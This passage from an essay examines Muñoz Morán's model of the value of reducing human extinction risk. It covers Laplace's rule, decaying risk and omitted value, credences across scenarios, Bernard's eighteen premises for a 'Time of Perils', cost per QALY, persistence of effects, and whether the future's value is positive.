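The model treats each risk path as known from the start. The alternative is to learn about the risk from how long humanity survives, as in the Forum commenter's example, where the risk per century is constant but unknown. The estimates follow Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of extinction at 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second if humanity survives the first, and 1/(n + 1) in the nth if it survives until then.

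Each civilisation's true risk stays constant in this example. But civilisations with a high risk tend to die early, so one that has survived for a long time probably has a low risk. A civilisation that had lasted two million years would have a two-in-three chance of lasting another million, compared with a 1 in 10⁴³ chance in the model.

Laplace's rule gives poor estimates for the near future, though. It puts the chance of extinction in the first century at 50%, much higher than the model's 20%. The estimate also depends on the unit of time. If we start by treating every level of risk per *year* as equally likely, the chance of extinction within a century rises to 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed a correction for this kind of problem in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. The estimate depends on when we start counting, too. Starting with the origin of *Homo sapiens*, about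 2,000 centuries ago, gives a risk of about 0.05% for the next century, but most of those centuries contained no nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens.

Muñoz Morán accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that risk is unlikely to stay constant over long periods, and welcomed the idea of a Time of Perils followed by decaying risk. He conceded that a tiny long-run risk might be more realistic, but pointed out that his default gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each century. He had no strong intuition about whether risk would rise or fall, and suggested that anyone who expected a long-lived civilisation could enter a much lower long-run risk. This is a significant concession, because that one change can matter more than everything else in his table.

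### The missing value in exponential decay

Exponential decay gives almost the same results as constant risk, even though it includes a long-run risk of only one in a billion a year, which we might expect to produce some of the highest values in the table.

One reason is that the risk declines so slowly that humanity has only a one-in-five-billion chance of surviving it. If the risk decayed 50 times faster, the chance would be 64%. Earlier results in the Muñoz Morán notebook, for an action that halves the risk, match this faster decay. In those results, with constant value, one year of protection is worth 14 times as much as under constant risk.

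The other reason is that the calculation stops too early. Muñoz Morán's footnotes mention limits of 120,000 and 100,000 years, but the code for the table stops the exponential decay scenarios after only 10,000. Either limit misses nearly all the value on three of the five value paths. Multiplying the chance of surviving the decline by the value of the future at the final risk level gives an estimate of what the table leaves out:

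| Value path | World-years counted | World-years left out |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 470 | 0.2 |
| Linear | 2,800 | 2 million |
| Quadratic | 30,000 | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Cubic | 500,000 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Logistic | 182 million | 200,000 |

The notebook's longest run supports the cubic estimate. Humanity has a 1.96-in-ten-billion chance of being alive in year 50 million, when a year is worth 1.25 × 10¹⁷ world-years. That one year adds 24.5 million world-years to the expected total, about 50 times as much as the first 10,000 years combined. All the years through year 50 million add up to about 3 × 10¹⁴ world-years, which is still less than a millionth of what the table leaves out.

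With the missing value included, five years of protection under exponential decay and cubic growth are worth about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ world-years instead of 0.56. That would make this scenario the most valuable of the twenty, worth about 25 billion times as much as the Time of Perils with cubic growth. Almost all of that value depends on humanity surviving, which has a one-in-five-billion chance, and then continuing to expand for billions of years.

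## What the model implies for giving priority to extinction risk

Muñoz Morán concluded that lowering extinction risk has vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which rests on many assumptions. He wrote that astronomical value "might be off the table after all", depending on which scenarios we allow and how we combine the probabilities we assign to them. So the case for giving priority to extinction risk depends largely on how likely the valuable scenarios are.

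### Averaging over the scenarios

A scenario with a one-in-a-million probability can still outweigh all the others if its total is finite but large enough. Muñoz Morán suggested that a minuscule credence in one scenario cannot outweigh the rest because all twenty totals are finite, but finite totals only rule out a scenario that outweighs the others at every probability above zero, however small.

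If the protection lasts five years, the action is worth 54,600 world-years under the Time of Perils with cubic growth, and 0.0005 under constant risk and constant value. For someone with a one-in-a-million credence in the first scenario, that scenario adds 0.055 world-years to the action's expected value. This is about 110 times what the second scenario would add if they were nearly certain of it. The two contributions would be equal if their credence in the first scenario were about one in 110 million.

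If all twenty scenarios are given equal credence, their average value is about 5,750 world-years, but the median is only about 0.65. More than 99% of the average comes from the four scenarios that combine either the Time of Perils or the two Great Filters with cubic or logistic growth.

These figures leave out the value missing from the exponential decay results. With that value included, exponential decay with cubic growth is worth about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ world-years. A one-in-a-billion credence in this scenario then contributes 1.4 million world-years, more than the Time of Perils would contribute if we were certain of it. So one of Muñoz Morán's own scenarios can outweigh the rest even at a tiny credence.

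Uncertainty about the long-run risk r can also make the average value of the future infinite again, because the value of a safe future is roughly proportional to 1/r^(n+1) when value grows as the nth power of time. If our probability density for r is proportional to r^k close to zero, the average is finite only if k is greater than n. With cubic growth, a finite average therefore requires the density to fall by more than a factor of eight each time r halves, which is a strong assumption about a quantity nobody can measure.

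Michael St Jules, a commenter on the Forum post, pointed out that any positive credence in a distribution that fails this test makes the overall expected value infinite or undefined. He thought that someone who simply adds up welfare and maximises its expected value would have to be overconfident to avoid this.

For a strict maximiser, then, a low credence in the valuable scenarios is not enough to dismiss them. It has to be extremely low.

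### Eighteen premises

How low should it be? Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, another report in the CURVE sequence, set out what might have to be true for one popular version of the Time of Perils. In this version, misaligned AI is the main danger now, and aligned AI later brings existential risk down to a very low level and keeps it there. He broke the case into 18 premises of four kinds:

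- **Danger now.** Advanced AI that can plan becomes feasible, people have strong incentives to deploy it, and aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones. Some misaligned systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity. Other risks matter too, but don't kill us before aligned AI arrives.
- **Safety later.** Aligned AI can deal with the other existential risks and with misaligned AI. It stays aligned indefinitely, no bad actor controls it, and no unknown danger appears.
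- **A large, good future.** AI helps create a great deal of value, human lives are good, and animals do not fare too badly. Digital minds matter morally and do not fare too badly either. Humanity does not meet aliens.
- **Ethics.** Value adds up across lives, and future lives count for nearly as much as present ones.

If each premise independently has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 are true is 0.00038%. At 75% each, it is 0.56%. Bernard warned readers not to take these numbers seriously, since some premises may be unnecessary and the premises are correlated. For example, an AI that can prevent engineered pandemics can probably also stop a rogue AI. Almost any claim can also look improbable when it is split into many steps. He still thought a low credence was reasonable, but he didn't defend a particular number.

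When a reader asked Bernard which premises he found weakest, he said he was least sure about the second group, especially whether AI could drastically reduce the other risks and stay aligned almost indefinitely. Even a very capable system might be unable to prevent a great-power war, and it might speed up an arms race. He thought the least plausible premise was that there are no unknown dangers.

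Bernard acknowledged the obvious reply that even a 10% chance might be enough when so many lives are at stake. In Muñoz Morán's model, a much smaller chance is enough, since a 0.00038% credence in the Time of Perils with cubic growth contributes 0.21 world-years, more than 400 times the value of the constant scenario. The contribution would fall below that scenario's value only if we gave each of the 18 premises an independent chance of less than about 36%.

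*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a similar argument. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity can ever reach near-zero risk, and only a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before then. Preventing a catastrophe is then 100 times less valuable, but that only reduces its value from 10⁵² happy lives, a number the essay takes from Bostrom, to 10⁵⁰.

This reply requires growth in value as well as safety. If value is constant and long-run risk is at its default, the Time of Perils is worth only 18 times as much as constant risk, so a 1% credence in it adds less than a fifth to the value of the constant scenario. Much of the argument therefore depends on the premises about a large future, which deserve at least as much attention as those about AI becoming safe.

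Some people also reject the decision rule. Bernard noted that relying on this case alone means letting probabilities below 1% drive our decisions, and perhaps accepting *fanaticism*, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any ordinary certain good. JKM replied in *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* (2023), a review of the whole series, that the alternatives have problems too. Contractualism, which asks what we could justify to each affected person, can favour spending a billion dollars to save one life for certain over spending it to almost certainly save many more. Risk aversion can lead to clearly bad choices and does not avoid fanaticism.

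JKM gave most credence to maximising expected value, and favoured weighing moral theories by their probability and by how much is at stake under each. With this approach, a huge value under one theory can outweigh all the others. The result is therefore sensitive to small probabilities of moral theories, just as it was to small probabilities of scenarios. JKM accepted that fanaticism was the "crunch point" and wanted more research on it.

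### What a reduction costs

Muñoz Morán's model includes no costs, so it cannot by itself rank extinction risk against other causes. A very good health charity might save a life for $5,000 and add 50 healthy years, which is $100 per QALY. In the least valuable scenario, an action that gives five years of protection gains 3.4 million QALYs, so it would match that charity if it cost about $340 million.

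Under the Time of Perils, the action's break-even price is about $6 billion if value stays constant and $620 billion if it grows linearly. If value grows cubically, the break-even price is $37,000 trillion, hundreds of times the world's annual economic output.

Eli Lifland collected some rough estimates of what such reductions might cost in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had suggested that an extra $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland assumed 30 years of spending, a total AI risk of 10% and eight billion people, which gives $375 per life saved. He also cited a proposal for a fund that would aim to cut existential risk by 0.01% for between $100 million and $1 billion. If that means 0.01 percentage points, the cost is $125–1,250 per life.

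For biosecurity, Lifland suggested $1,000–10,000 per life, which was one or two orders of magnitude more optimistic than the estimate he started from.

These figures count only people alive today. Under constant risk and constant value, preventing extinction now also secures an expected 449 world-years, or about 381 QALYs for each of today's eight billion people. If we count only the next century, it secures about 76. Dividing by these numbers gives a rough cost per QALY:

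| Estimate | Cost per present life | Per QALY, next 100 years | Per QALY, whole future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% fund | $125–1,250 | $1.60–16 | $0.33–3.30 |
| AI safety | $375 | $5 | $1 |
| Biosecurity, optimistic | $1,000–10,000 | $13–130 | $2.60–26 |
| Biosecurity, conservative | $100,000 | $1,300 | $260 |

Even in the least valuable of the twenty scenarios, most of these estimates come to less than $100 per QALY. Reducing extinction risk might therefore deserve a lot of money even if the future's value isn't astronomical. But the cost figures are several years old and partly guesswork, and the fund's figure is a target. If the true cost is nearer the conservative biosecurity figure, health charities are more cost-effective in this scenario.

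Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities examined the shorter horizon in *Is x-risk the most cost-effective …?* (2023), which leaves out all benefits beyond the next few generations. According to JKM's summary, she found that under plausible assumptions, work on existential risk may not be orders of magnitude better than the best options in other causes, especially for risk-averse people. The table's next-century column is broadly consistent with this. In that column, AI safety is 20 times cheaper than the health benchmark, and conservative biosecurity is 13 times more expensive.

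Rethink Priorities also built a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model to compare interventions and research projects under many assumptions. JKM reported, among other lessons, that the value of reducing existential risk varies widely and depends on how the future population changes. Rare combinations of extreme inputs could also determine the comparison, just as four of the twenty scenarios determine the average here. The organisation's co-CEOs ended the series by promising to use several decision theories, rather than expected value alone, in future modelling.

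### Can the effects last?

Muñoz Morán wrote that great value requires relatively high persistence, and that such persistence may be implausible. JKM also listed persistence among the conditions that might have to hold for extinction risk to be by far the top priority. But under the Time of Perils with cubic growth, even a single year of protection is worth 10,900 world-years.

JKM thought that the effects of some interventions might not fade at all. Humanity can avoid extinction this century and still die out in the next, but other states may be harder to leave. If the first country to build artificial general intelligence gains immense power, for example, its values might shape everything afterwards. The welfare of artificial minds might also become hard to change once they have spread. Nudging the world towards a better permanent state could then have lasting effects, and nobody else would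 get a later chance to do the same.

JKM called this very speculative and objected that a better permanent state may be worth little if we go extinct anyway. Artificial minds might outlive humanity, but Muñoz Morán's model could not count that benefit.

Settling other planets is another possible source of lasting safety. Arepo, the Forum commenter who raised it, suggested the formula

risk = a(1 − b)^(p − 1)

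where a is the risk to a civilisation on one planet, p is the number of planets, and b is the fraction of the risk that each extra planet removes. If a is today's default of 0.2229% a year and each planet halves the risk, eleven planets bring it down to about one in 460,000 a year. This is far below the model's long-run risk.

The formula assumes that no danger can strike every planet at once. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes Ord's warning that risks such as war and tyranny are correlated between planets, and that a few, such as unaligned AI, are almost completely correlated. If a tenth of today's risk threatened every planet at once, total risk could never fall below about 0.022% a year, over twice the default long-run risk, however many planets people settled. The essay questions whether misaligned AI belongs in this group, since it would have to reach the other planets.

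Even if no single intervention brings settlement much closer, as Muñoz Morán replied, lasting effects can make up for a small contribution. Under constant risk and constant value, 2,000 years of protection are worth 89 times as much as five years, so an action that protects for 2,000 years can be 89 times weaker than one that protects for five and do as much good. Under the Time of Perils with cubic growth, it can be 37 times weaker. These comparisons assume that protection starts immediately, which would not be true of a Mars colony.

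In 2024 Vasco Grilo, the reader who had questioned the term "basis point", made a more general objection. Preventing near-term extinction makes worlds with almost no value less likely, but he expected the probability to move mostly to worlds that are only slightly better, leaving astronomically good futures about as unlikely as before.

Muñoz Morán's equation instead assumes that a world that narrowly escapes extinction has the same prospects from then on as any other surviving world. If rescued worlds have only a fraction q of the usual chance of reaching the distant future, nearly all of the long-term gain is multiplied by q. A q below 1 is quite plausible, because a world that came close to extinction may be badly governed or full of dangerous weapons. But under the Time of Perils with cubic growth, q would have to be about one in 100 million to bring the gain down to the model's lowest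 result. Grilo's argument gives a reason to doubt that q equals 1, but it doesn't provide a mechanism that would make q so small.

Another kind of fading comes from our own uncertainty. In a separate CURVE post, Bernard used randomised trials from development economics to estimate how quickly forecasts of an intervention's impact get worse over longer periods. He concluded that we should give less weight to estimates about the more distant future. In the standard Bayesian calculation, an estimate gets the weight

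V_prior / (V_prior + V_noise)

where V_prior is the variance of our beliefs before seeing the estimate and V_noise is the variance of its error. If the two are equal, the weight is one half. If the noise is nine times larger, the weight is one tenth.

Grilo replied in the comments on JKM's review that Bernard had kept V_prior the same at every time horizon. If our prior uncertainty grows as fast as the noise, the weight does not fall. JKM also doubted whether evidence from development programmes applies to other interventions. It is especially hard to apply to extinction, because nobody can run trials on that.

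### A longer future or a better one

All of Muñoz Morán's value paths are positive. If the future instead has a probability p of being good and is otherwise equally bad, the expected value of preventing extinction is (2p − 1) times what it would be if the future were certain to be good. At p = 60%, the expected value is one-fifth as large. At 50% it is zero, and below 50% preventing extinction does harm in expectation. The harm is greater if the future is longer or its value grows faster.

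So whether the future's value is positive or negative needs a separate argument. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, added that even if we are confident that survival is good, how good it is may determine how much weight to put on extinction risk. That value could depend heavily on animals. Bernard noted that if people take farming and wild ecosystems to other planets, animal welfare could outweigh human welfare in moral importance.

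*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* examines how risk aversion makes the problem worse. Suppose a good future is worth 1, a bad one −1 and extinction 0. If survival has a 60% chance of leading to a good future and a 40% chance of leading to a bad one, its expected value is 0.2. One way to model risk aversion is to square the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. Survival is then worth −1 + 0.6² × 2 = −0.28, which is worse than extinction. This result may be unwelcome to people who adopt risk aversion to avoid betting on tiny probabilities.

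One reply is that we should survive and let our descendants decide whether to settle space, since they will know more than we do. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* gives this reply little weight, though it defends the view in its title. Most of the expected harm probably comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would choose worse than we would.

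The same essay points out that human extinction might not leave the universe empty, because aliens, another species from Earth or an uncontrolled AI might spread through space instead. If their civilisation would be worth half as much as ours, preventing our extinction would gain only half of the distant value. If it would be terrible, our survival would be worth more than the model implies.

We could also try to make the future better instead of more likely. In Muñoz Morán's equation, raising the value of every future year by a fraction g adds g × E(w) to the expected total. Five years of the default reduction in extinction risk add about 0.0000011 × E(w), so a lasting improvement of one part in 900,000 would do as much good in almost any of the twenty scenarios. Removing all extinction risk for the next century would raise the chance of surviving the century from 80% to 100%. That would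 add as much expected value after the century as making every later year 25% better.

E(w) appears on both sides of this comparison, so it largely cancels out. An astronomically valuable future gives us equally strong reasons to protect it and to improve it. The choice between them depends on how much of each we can achieve with the same money. JKM pointed to Ord's work on lasting enhancements, whose value also grows with the quality and length of the future. If such improvements last, longtermists could have good options besides preventing extinction.

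Rethink Priorities addressed this comparison in March 2025, when it revisited the 2023 report and introduced a broader framework that covers both the length and quality of the future.
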